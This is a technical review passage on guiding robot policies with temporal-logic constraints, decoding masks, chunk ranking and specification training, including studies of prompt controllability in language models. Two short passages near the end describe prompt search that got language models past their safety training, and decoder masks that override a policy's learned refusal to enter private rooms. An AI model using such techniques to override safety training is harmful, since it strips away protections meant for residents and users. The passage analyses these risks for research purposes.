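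A state from which the task can no longer succeed has a value of zero. Suppose b must not happen before a, and a chunk leads to a with probability 0.8, to b with probability 0.1 and to neither with probability 0.1. Its score is 0.72 + 0 + 0.081 = 0.801. A chunk that is certain to lead to neither scores 0.81, so the program would choose it instead. At this discount of 0.9, raising the probability of b by one percentage point cancels a nine-point increase in the probability of a. At a discount of 0.5, it cancels only a one-point increase, so the discount also determines how cautious the robot is.

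Zoellner and colleagues derive their score from exact conditioning, which multiplies a chunk's probability by its chance of success. Multiplying by these scores would hardly change the policy's behaviour, since 0.882 is only 8 percent more than 0.819, but ranking always selects the chunk with the highest score, however small the difference. The policy's own probabilities then affect only which candidates appear. With 32 candidates, ranking can make a chunk at most 32 times as likely as before, which limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence at each choice to ln 32, or about 3.5 nats.

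The network predicts which conditions will hold next but not for how long. The automaton must therefore end up in the same state whether a condition lasts for one step or a hundred. Zoellner and colleagues prove that their calculation is exact for formulas that meet this requirement, if the predicted probabilities are right and the conditions are independent. One of their instructions can violate the requirement. It tells the robot to press a button and requires a sliding door to be on the right at some later step. If the door is already there, pressing for one step advances the automaton once and pressing for two steps advances it twice, although the robot hasn't moved the door.

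The independence assumption is also an approximation. If the network gives "drawer open" and "drawer closed" a probability of 0.5 each, multiplying them gives a probability of 0.25 that both are true. The program leaves out impossible combinations like this one, but the remaining probabilities then add up to less than 1.

### Sequences assembled from single-goal demonstrations

Zoellner and colleagues tested whether the method could build tasks that nobody had demonstrated, using a point that moves between four coloured regions. Every demonstration went from a random starting position to a single region. The test formulas required visiting one region, two in order, three in order, and so on. The point satisfied every formula in all runs. It also satisfied a more complex formula that combined goals that could be reached in any order, a choice between two sequences, and regions to avoid.

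The researchers compared this with two methods that generate a whole path at once. In the first, *LTLDoG* (Feng, Luan and colleagues, 2024), a diffusion model generates a path of states and actions together. At every denoising step, the program estimates the finished path and uses the gradient of a score similar to robustness to push it towards satisfying the formula. This version only works for conditions that a program can express as smooth functions, such as the distance to a region. For other conditions, Feng and colleagues train a network to predict the score from the unfinished path and the formula.

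The second method takes the formula as an input to the model. *TeLoGraF* (Meng and Fan, 2025) turns the formula into a graph with one node for each operator and each basic condition. A neural network converts the graph into a list of numbers, and a flow-matching model uses these to generate the path. Meng and Fan trained the system on about 200,000 formulas, with example paths from existing planning programs. In their tests, it generated paths 10 to 100 times faster than classical planners.

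For formulas with a single goal, both models always generated states that satisfied the formula, but when the point executed the accompanying actions, its path often did not. These models generate states and actions together, and nothing forces them to match. LTLDoG's score in this test depends only on the states, so the gradient can move a planned position into the blue region without a matching change in the actions. Small mismatches can also add up over the 128 steps of an LTLDoG path or the 64 steps of a TeLoGraF path. Measuring success on the generated states alone would have missed the problem. The newer method depends less on a long prediction because it updates the automaton with the actual conditions after every eight actions.

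LTLDoG's results dropped quickly as the formulas became longer, and TeLoGraF could handle only a single goal. The comparison puts TeLoGraF at a disadvantage because it was designed to learn from many kinds of formulas but received only single-goal examples. Similarly, Feng and colleagues expect LTLDoG to join pieces of different paths only if its training data is varied enough. The test measures how well each method uses single-goal data. TeLoGraF might do much better with examples of longer tasks, but Zoellner and colleagues object that the number of examples needed grows too fast, since every additional event multiplies the possible combinations.

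DOPPLER (Feng, Luan and colleagues, 2024, *Diffusion Meets Options*), an earlier method from the LTLDoG group, also plans in short segments. A diffusion model proposes segments, and a learned critic chooses among them. The critic estimates future reward from the current state, the segment and the rest of the formula. Completing the formula gives a reward of 1, and making it impossible to complete gives −1. The critic can therefore learn that a segment makes a later part of the task easier, which a model that predicts only the next event can't. However, the critic has to be trained on example formulas. Feng and colleagues found that it worked well on new formulas with the same structure as those in training. Zoellner and colleagues' network doesn't use the formula at all, so a new task requires only a new automaton.

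Two related methods assemble new tasks from learned parts. In *Jointly Learning Predicates and Actions Enables Zero-Shot Skill Composition* (2026), one model generates actions and predicted conditions together, and a planner sequences the learned skills. *Zero-Shot Trajectory Planning for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks* (2025) first searches for timed waypoints, then joins them with generated path segments, and it gives a formal proof that this procedure succeeds.

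### Composite instructions on a simulated tabletop

CALVIN is a simulated tabletop where a robot arm can operate a button, a light switch, a drawer and a sliding door. Zoellner and colleagues trained a diffusion policy on six hours of recordings of people playing with these objects. The policy receives no instruction, so by itself it may begin any of the behaviours in the recordings.

The robot carried out a single specified behaviour, such as opening the drawer, in 91 percent of runs on average. DynaGuide, which steers a policy towards a goal image, and ITPS, which uses a target position, had lower averages. They also require the operator to supply the image or position, whereas the automaton requires only the name of a condition.

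The composite instructions included a choice between behaviours, several behaviours in any order, a cycle that the researchers stopped after two rounds, and a chain of four behaviours: press the button, move the door to the right, turn off the light and close the drawer. The success rate for composite instructions was 99 percent, higher than for single behaviours. The researchers attribute the increase to having cleared the table of loose blocks, which were not among the conditions the network could predict. This made the scene easier than in the single-behaviour tests. Repeated attempts may also have helped, because the automaton doesn't advance when the robot fails to press the button, so the robot can try again.

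The researchers also tested FLOWER, a vision-language-action model trained on the same tabletop data that takes instructions in words. It reliably carried out single behaviours but failed on the longer instructions. Results improved when a language model split each instruction into simple commands in advance, although the plan still fell short on instructions with branches and cycles. When the language model also received a record of what the robot had completed, it matched the automaton-based method. A program can evidently keep track of such tasks without temporal logic, and the automaton's advantage in this test was that it needed much less computation.

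Some instructions added a safety constraint, such as keeping the gripper open while closing the drawer or keeping the arm out of a region while turning off the light. FLOWER completed such tasks but ignored the constraint. Sampling several of its chunks and choosing the one with the highest robustness made it only slightly safer. Zoellner and colleagues instead used the gradient of the robustness to correct their own policy's chunks, both during denoising and in ten further steps afterwards, and report near-perfect success. Ranking can select a chunk that leads to a closed drawer, but a policy may rarely propose one that does so with the gripper open.

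### Pouring crackers with a real robot

The third experiment used a UR5e, an industrial robot arm, and a box of crackers. In 130 demonstrations, people had the robot pick up the box, pour into the left bowl, the right bowl or both, and put the box down. The network predicted whether the robot had grabbed the box, whether it had poured into the left bowl, and whether it had poured into the right one. The researchers then specified which bowl to use, a region to avoid, or an angle to maintain until the box was near the bowl. The robot completed all the instructions they tested, and it succeeded in all five runs when told to alternate between the bowls. That result is encouraging but imprecise, because a robot with a true success rate of only 55 percent would still succeed in all five runs about one time in 20.

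The comparison method, STL-GPC, adapts generative predictive control (GPC), a ranking method described in *Inference-Time Enhancement of Generative Robot Policies via Predictive World Modeling* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2025). GPC samples several chunks from a frozen policy, predicts their results with a learned world model and executes the chunk with the highest predicted reward. STL-GPC uses the robustness of a signal temporal logic formula as the reward.

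STL-GPC poured into the specified bowl more often than the unguided policy, but less reliably than the automaton-based method. Zoellner and colleagues explain that the arm often committed to one bowl before the predicted robustness differed clearly between the two. By the time a chunk came close enough to a bowl to affect the score, the policy was already pouring into the wrong one.

With safety constraints, STL-GPC sometimes did worse than the unguided policy. The researchers attribute this to using one number for both the goal and the constraint. The rule for "and" may contribute to the problem, because it takes the smaller of two values. Suppose the arm has to reach a bowl and stay out of a region, and the program compares two chunks:

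| Chunk | Margin for reaching the bowl (m) | Margin for avoiding the region (m) | Combined robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.30 | 0.05 | −0.30 |
| Second | −0.28 | −0.05 | −0.28 |

The second chunk enters the forbidden region but has the higher score, because it ends two centimetres closer to the bowl. As long as the bowl is far away, the goal determines the ranking and the constraint has no effect. The goal and the constraint conflicted directly when the box had to stay upright until it was near the bowl, because the score for pouring rewarded tilting it. Zoellner and colleagues avoid these problems by choosing events with the automaton and using robustness only for the safety constraint.

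### Behaviours that the policy rarely proposes

Ranking can choose only among chunks the policy has generated. If each sample contains the required behaviour with probability p, then at least one of 32 samples contains it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^32.

| Probability per sample | Chance of at least one in 32 | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 81% | 59 |
| 0.01 | 28% | 299 |
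| 0.001 | 3% | 2,995 |

Each new set of candidates gives the robot another chance to select the right behaviour, but the policy's probabilities change as the robot moves. Once the hand has gripped the drawer handle, the policy may propose almost nothing except pulling. This helps if the task requires an open drawer. Otherwise, the robot may have to finish opening it before the policy proposes the right behaviour again.

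An arm has far too many possible motions to test them all, so ranking can't produce a motion that leads to the charger if the policy never learned one. A mask on a short list of actions doesn't have this limitation. Yüksel and Aksaray's decoder tests all six navigation moves, including those to which the policy assigns very low probability.

Ranking more candidates helps only up to a point. Qi and colleagues tested GPC on a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. The average overlap between block and target was 0.812 without ranking, 0.898 with 100 candidates, 0.932 with 1,000 and 0.934 with 5,000. Replacing the learned world model with the true simulator gave 0.952, so prediction errors probably accounted for some of the remaining gap to full overlap.

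For DOPPLER, Feng and colleagues also worried that most samples would be slight variations of a few common behaviours. They therefore push the samples in a batch apart while the diffusion model generates them, so that a small batch covers more behaviours. They also tried guiding the samples directly with the critic's gradient, but this tended to produce poor trajectories.

### Greedy choices and a fixed set of conditions

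The program greedily executes the chunk with the highest immediate score. On the tabletop, the network predicted only one event ahead, which can leave the program with no basis for choosing between chunks. Suppose a robot has to reach a charger behind a closed door, and the formula mentions only the charger. Opening the door would be the next event, but it wouldn't advance the automaton, so a chunk that leads to an open door scores no higher than one that leads to an open drawer. The method can also predict several events in a row and add up the values of the resulting states. With two events, the network could learn that robots often reach the charger after opening the door, and the chunk that leads to the open door would score higher.

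The method also doesn't guarantee success. An older controller for fully predictable systems does, because it permits only plans that bring the automaton closer to acceptance. Zoellner and colleagues made this requirement a preference because, when predictions are uncertain, there may be no chunk that meets it. The robot can choose the best of 32 bad candidates and still make no progress. Yüksel and Aksaray's look-ahead avoids this, as long as its predictions are correct, by always keeping one known way to finish.

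Deadlines are also difficult. The automaton can represent "the stove, then the charger" but not "the charger within 60 steps", because linear temporal logic has no time windows. An engineer could add a step counter, but the automaton's state would then change at every step. The calculation would no longer be exact, because it requires that the length of time a condition lasts not matter.

The operator can combine the conditions freely but can't add a new one without retraining the network. The program also has to detect which conditions currently hold. In CALVIN, it read them from the simulator's internal state, which the network also used for its predictions, although the policy received camera images. On the real robot, a separate program tracked the position and orientation of the box. If the tracking program wrongly reported that the robot had poured into the left bowl, the automaton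 would advance, and the robot would turn to the right bowl with the left one still empty.

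## How much control a decoding constraint gives

Control theory has precise terms for what an operator can make a system do. An output is reachable from a starting state if some sequence of inputs leads the system to it, and the reachable set contains all such outputs. A system is controllable over a set of outputs if it can reach every one of them from every starting state. With ten moves, the corridor robot can reach the charger from six cells away but not from twelve, so it is not controllable over any set of outputs that includes the charger.

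### Steering a model through its prompt

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, applied these terms to language models. The state is the text so far, and the input is the tokens an operator inserts. Using 5,000 short excerpts from Wikipedia, they searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that would make a chosen token the most probable next token. When the target was the token that actually came next in the article, the search succeeded more than 97 percent of the time for each of three models. When the target was one of the 75 tokens that were already most probable, it succeeded at least 85 percent of the time. With targets from the whole range of probabilities, the success rate for Falcon-7b fell to 46 percent. Even so, a prompt of four tokens or fewer was sometimes enough to make one of the least probable tokens the most probable.

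These figures are lower bounds, because the search may miss a prompt that works. Bhargava and colleagues also derive a limit on how much any prompt can change the output of one self-attention layer, the part of a transformer that passes information between tokens. That output combines contributions from the fixed text and the prompt. If part of the fixed text's contribution points in a different direction from the desired output, the prompt has to cancel that part. Each prompt token can cancel at most γ, an amount that depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the permitted length of the token vectors. If the unwanted part is larger than kγ, no prompt of k tokens can produce the desired output. For example, if the unwanted part has size 5 and γ is 0.4, no prompt of 12 tokens or fewer can work. Nobody can yet calculate this limit for a whole model.

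*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) treats the model as a black box and measures a property of its output, such as how formal a text is on a scale from 0 to 1. The method divides the scale into N bins, sends the model randomly chosen requests, and records which bins the outputs fall into. If a bin receives a share p of the outputs, m independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − p)^m. The chance of missing at least one of N such bins is at most N(1 − p)^m. With ten bins and a p of 0.05, 104 samples are enough to keep this chance below 5 percent.

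To estimate which bins are controllable, the researchers repeat the procedure for many randomly chosen conversation openings and keep only the bins that the model reached from all of them. Their definition of controllable is slightly weaker than the classical one, because it only requires that the model can reach a bin from a large share of openings, such as 90 percent. For that share, sampling 57 openings keeps the expected error below 5 percent with 95 percent confidence, if the estimate for each opening is correct.

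Even simple properties were often not controllable. In one test, Cheng and colleagues asked three language models with 3 to 4 billion parameters for a story of a given formality, then told them after each attempt how formal the story had been. None covered the whole formality scale within five turns, although two did when the first request included five examples. The models often overshot after feedback. A model that can cover the scale may still miss the value the user asked for. A version of Qwen with 14 billion parameters missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, while random answers would miss it by 0.33. The image model that was best at counting was typically off by 3.5 objects when asked for 0 to 20.

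The two studies measure different kinds of reachability. Cheng and colleagues sample ordinary requests, so an output they never observe may still be reachable with the strange prompts an optimizer finds. Both studies control the model only through prompts, although GenCtrl's definitions would also cover other interventions, including constraints on decoding.

### Why forcing an output proves little

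Reachability is trivial for a decoder that can mask actions. If the decoder masks every action but one, that action's probability rises to 1, however low it was before. By doing this at every step, the decoder can make a policy produce any sequence of actions on the policy's list, from any starting state. The policy's output is then fully controllable by the definition above.

Bhargava and colleagues' definition allows something similar, because the operator can write tokens directly into the text and so could write the whole desired output. They exclude this as a "trivial solution" and study only what the model itself produces in response to a prompt. It is harder to separate the operator's choices from the model's with a mask, because a mask may leave one option at some steps and several at others.

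A mask would constrain an untrained network just as well as a trained one. If a decoder forces the six left moves that take the corridor robot to its charger, the robot arrives whatever probabilities the network assigned to them. Yüksel and Aksaray's guarantee likewise depends on the dynamics model and the second policy, not on the quality of the base policy. A base policy that chose among all moves at random would also satisfy the specification in every run, though it would be much worse at finding the laptop. A satisfaction rate of 100 percent is therefore evidence about the constraint, not about the policy's competence.

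Yüksel and Aksaray's experiments don't compare SPOC with the random policy under the same constraint. If the random policy found the laptop nearly as often, the constraint and the layout of the house would explain most of SPOC's success.

Control over actions also doesn't guarantee control over what happens in the world. A decoder can force a robot to execute "forward" 20 times, but the robot won't reach a charger behind a closed door. The robot's body and surroundings determine which physical outcomes it can reach. Constrained decoding can only select among those outcomes, and selecting well requires correct predictions.

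### What to measure instead

A decoding constraint can force any output, so a test of control has to measure the result in the world and the contribution of each part of the system. It should first check whether the robot's executed path satisfied the specification, because a generated plan may satisfy it when the robot's movements don't. It should then measure how often the robot still completes its original task, since Yüksel and Aksaray's constraint lowered that rate for every policy they tested.

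A third measure is the minimum change to the base policy, ln(1/Z), which is larger when the required behaviour was less likely under that policy. It is 13.3 nats for docking in the corridor and 0.33 nats for keeping SPOC out of the forbidden zones. Dictating the direct route to the charger move by move requires a change of 13.8 nats, only slightly above the minimum for docking, so the requirement to dock leaves the policy little freedom.

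A policy may be capable of the behaviour even when the value is high. A household policy may almost never drive to a charger when told to find an alarm clock, yet do so reliably when told to find the charger. The decoder would then be overriding the current instruction but could still use a skill the policy has. If the policy also fails when given the direct instruction, the constraint has to supply the skill. Testing the requirement as an ordinary instruction would help distinguish these cases.

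The amount of knowledge built into the constraint also matters, and it varies widely between the methods.

| Method | Supplied from outside | Left to the policy |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDec | Forbidden zones, the robot's position, a motion model | The task and the choice among permitted moves |
| Yüksel and Aksaray | The same kind of information, plus a map of the required places and a second policy that can reach them | The search for the object and the choice among permitted moves |
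| RAGu | A recorded demonstration of a similar task | The details of the motion |
| *hint²* | An automaton, a way to detect conditions, a network that predicts the next event | The motions that bring each event about |

Of these, *hint²* relies most on the policy to achieve the required event, because the program selects an outcome and the policy generates the motion.

### Steering a policy that is already succeeding

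The tests of AEGIS showed that a constraint can harm performance on the original task by taking the robot into unfamiliar situations. *RL²-VLA* (Tan, Shailesh and colleagues, 2026) studied the related question of whether steering helps or harms depending on how well the policy is doing at the time.

One method steers the base policy with a second, smaller policy instead of a logical rule. The smaller policy is trained with offline reinforcement learning on the same data as the base policy, and it takes the base policy's internal representation of the scene as input. Each denoising update uses a weighted average of the two policies' velocities. The weight varies randomly around one half to produce varied candidate motions, and a separate model picks the best one.

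Tan and colleagues first tested this on recorded demonstrations. They measured how far the base policy's action was from the demonstrator's, then selected the 1,024 situations with the largest errors and the 1,024 with the smallest. Where the errors were large, steering brought the best candidate closer to the demonstrated action than any other method they tried. Where they were small, steering was among the worst methods and did more harm than sampling the base policy with reworded instructions. The selection may exaggerate this contrast, because a method that departs from the base policy will tend to look better in situations chosen for that policy's large errors and worse in those chosen for its small ones.

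Tests with a moving robot don't have this problem. A failure detector reads the base policy's internal state, and the program steers only when the detector predicts a failure. The table gives average task success rates in simulation, as percentages.

| Policy and test | Reworded instructions, no steering | Steering all the time | Steering when failure is predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, unfamiliar instructions | 50.2 | 57.8 | 60.3 |
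| π0, unfamiliar objects and scenes | 45.3 | 46.5 | 53.8 |
| π0.5, unfamiliar instructions | 31.8 | 33.8 | 42.7 |

Constant steering was better than none in all three tests. Selective steering was better still, succeeding 14.2 percentage points more often than constant steering on a real robot. In one task, the robot had to put a roll of tape into a toolbox. The base policy alone could grasp the tape but often hit the side of the box, while constant steering made the grasp less accurate. With selective steering, the base policy grasped the tape, and the small policy then helped lift it high enough to clear the side.

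The researchers trained the failure detector on 300 simulated trial runs per task, and it didn't work on the real robot until they had collected new runs there. They also tried three sensitivity settings for each task and kept the best, which may make selective steering look slightly better than it would on a new task.

The finding carries over only partly to constraints. Tan and colleagues steer the policy to help it with its own task, so they can stop whenever it is doing well. A decoder that enforces a constraint may have to interfere even when the policy is succeeding, for example when a robot that is successfully searching for an alarm clock is about to miss its deadline for docking. The only choice is whether the decoder interferes at the last moment, as Yüksel and Aksaray's mask does, or earlier, as exact conditioning does. English and colleagues argue that late corrections are especially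 disruptive, whereas Tan and colleagues' results suggest the same of unnecessary corrections. Comparing task success under early and late intervention, with the same specification, would show which effect is larger.

### Training the policy on specifications

A policy can also be trained to satisfy specifications by itself, without a constrained decoder. *Logically Constrained Robotics Transformers for Enhanced Perception-Action Planning* (Kapoor, Vemprala and Kapoor, 2024) did this for a point moving in a plane with several target regions and one obstacle. Its model, PASTEL, is a transformer that receives the text of a signal temporal logic formula at every step and predicts states and actions. An optimizer generated 20,000 example trajectories that satisfied the formulas.

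PASTEL raised the share of trajectories that satisfied their formula from 14 to 26 percent, 41 to 75 percent and 46 to 71 percent for three types of formula. The paper reports a 74.3 percent improvement, which is the average of the three relative gains, but the average gain in percentage points is about 24. Three quarters of trajectories still failed to satisfy the most complex formula, which offered a choice between regions, and satisfaction dropped when the regions in the formula differed from those in training. The measurements cover generated trajectories, not movements that a robot executed.

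In *Logic-VLA*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger policy, π0.5, to fly a simulated quadcopter through warehouses. The policy takes camera images, an instruction to visit some regions in order, and a formula about the drone's position. A network converts the formula's structure into tokens that the policy receives along with the instruction. In training, the policy first imitates flights that satisfied a formula, then learns from pairs of similar flights, one that satisfied the formula and one that violated it.

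The next table gives the percentage of flights that satisfied the formula, then the percentage that completed the instructed task. "New values" refers to formulas of a familiar type with unfamiliar numbers.

| Training method | Formulas from training | New values | New types of formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on formulas | 41.3 / 90.5 | 50.0 / 93.9 | 56.8 / 89.3 |
| Imitation only | 61.7 / 87.2 | 59.5 / 91.2 | 64.5 / 85.2 |
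| Imitation and direct maximization of robustness | 76.2 / 68.5 | 71.1 / 75.9 | 77.5 / 68.6 |
| The same, with robustness weighted twice as heavily | 78.8 / 45.0 | 72.1 / 47.4 | 81.8 / 42.0 |
| Logic-VLA | 82.0 / 89.0 | 74.8 / 92.2 | 82.0 / 87.5 |

Directly maximizing robustness hurt task performance because robustness keeps rising after the drone has satisfied the formula. If the drone has to stay above 2 metres, flying at 5 metres scores better than flying at 2.5, even if the target region is at 2.5. Learning from pairs avoids this by teaching the policy which flights comply, without rewarding larger margins.

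Logic-VLA needs no dynamics model, map or second policy while the drone is flying, and a single policy can handle many formulas. But it doesn't guarantee that a flight will satisfy its formula. Between 18 and 25 percent of flights still violated the formula, which would be far too many for a geofence around an airport. Wang and colleagues built 13,494 training pairs from 3,000 recorded flights.

Logic-VLA's base policy already satisfied the formulas in about half of its flights without being given them, whereas the unmodified policies in Yüksel and Aksaray's three-region test never complied. Logic-VLA's results therefore don't show that this kind of training can make a very rare event happen. The first stage of training needs recorded flights that satisfy the formula, so it can't use a requirement that no recording meets. Wang and colleagues also assume that the formula never conflicts with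 the instruction.

A third approach adds the specification to the training objective. Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues, in *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, start with the two sequence models from 2021, Decision Transformer and Trajectory Transformer. During training, the model generates sample trajectories, and a differentiable version of an automaton estimates the probability that they satisfy the formula. The training loss is

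L = w · (−ln P) + (1 − w) · L(data),

where P is this probability, L(data) is the usual error in predicting the recorded trajectories, and w sets the balance between them. Decision Transformer generates actions but not states, so it also needs a learned dynamics model during training. Once training is over, neither model needs the automaton to choose its actions.

The test environment was a grid with goals and bombs. Without the extra term, Decision Transformer hit a bomb in every run. With the formula "never a bomb, and eventually a goal" and a w of 0.9, it always avoided the bombs and reached a goal. Trajectory Transformer's satisfaction rate for the same formula rose only from 1.8 to 4.7 percent. Ansarifard and colleagues can't yet explain the difference between the two models and describe the results as preliminary. Unlike Logic-VLA, the trained models don't take the formula as an input,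 so they have to be retrained for each new requirement.

Training and constrained decoding could also complement each other. If training raised the corridor robot's chance of docking in time from 1.76 in a million to one in ten, the minimum change the decoder must make to the policy to guarantee docking would fall from 13.3 to 2.3 nats. Tests of SafeDec on policies trained for safety combined the two methods to enforce prohibitions, but not to guarantee that an event happens.

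### Errors in the specification

A decoder that enforces a specification perfectly also enforces any mistakes in it. In Ansarifard and colleagues' experiment, one formula required only that the robot avoid bombs, though whoever wrote it presumably also wanted the robot to reach a goal. With this formula, Decision Transformer avoided the bombs in every run but reached a goal in only half of them, and its average reward was slightly lower than without the formula.

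The charger requirement from earlier examples has similar gaps. F(0,60) charger is satisfied as soon as the robot touches the docking zone, so the robot may leave immediately without charging. Requiring it to stay for ten steps closes that gap. If "at the charger" means that the distance is below 0.5 metres, a robot on the other side of a thin wall would also count as docked. A reader of the formula may miss this problem because it lies in the definition of "at the charger".

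Such errors matter more in a hard constraint than in an ordinary instruction, because the policy can't compensate for them. Suppose a child is sitting in the corridor when the robot has no slack left. The policy's camera images show the child, so it assigns a very low probability to moving forward. But the decoder's map doesn't include the child, so the mask leaves only the forward move, and the robot makes it however low its probability.

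An operator could have the decoder pause when the permitted actions have a very low total probability under the base policy. The threshold would need careful tuning, because even when nothing is wrong, the corridor robot makes eight forced moves that each have a probability of only 0.1. A pause could also make the robot miss its deadline, so the operator would have to give up the guarantee in those cases. An independent collision sensor would detect this danger more reliably, but it wouldn't detect other mistakes in the specification.

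### Whose requirement the decoder enforces

Masking works the same way whether a requirement is helpful or harmful. The decoder that sends a robot to its charger could also send it into a room that the resident wants it to avoid. If the manufacturer has trained the policy to stay out of private rooms, that training only gives certain moves low probabilities, which a mask can override. The method therefore gives control to whoever writes the specification, who may not be the person giving the robot its instructions.

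Prompts can also override training. Bhargava and colleagues point out that the method they used to find longer prompts had already made language models produce objectionable content despite their safety training. That method has to search for a prompt that works, whereas someone who controls the decoder can force the output directly with a mask.

A manufacturer could require every operator to combine their specification with a fixed set of prohibitions. The decoder would then permit only actions that satisfy both. If the two conflict, there may be no action left to choose, so the system also needs a rule for which one takes priority. The prohibitions protect people only if the operator can't replace the decoder, since they are not part of the policy.

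### Behaviour and disposition

A mask changes a robot's actions but not the policy's parameters. Given the same images, instruction and history, the policy computes the same logits with or without the mask. This makes masks useful for temporary requirements. Yüksel and Aksaray's robots could resume their search after visiting the stove and the charger because the detour hadn't altered the policy. The forced moves can still affect later choices, since they become part of the history that the transformer takes as input.

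Training changes the model's probabilities, so the new behaviour persists without a constrained decoder. It can also change more than the operator intended, as Wang and colleagues found when directly maximizing robustness cut task success to less than half. A prompt leaves the parameters unchanged and shifts the probabilities only while it remains in the input.

A policy's good behaviour under a mask doesn't show how it would behave without one. SPOC never entered the forbidden zones under SafeDec's hard mask, but it would sometimes enter them again if the decoder failed or if someone installed the policy on a robot without that decoder.

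The decoder can provide evidence about the policy itself by logging, at each step, the total probability the policy gave to the masked actions. If that total stays high throughout a long period of perfect compliance, the constraint is still what prevents violations. If the total falls after further training, the policy has become less likely to break the rule on its own, at least in the situations the robot encountered.
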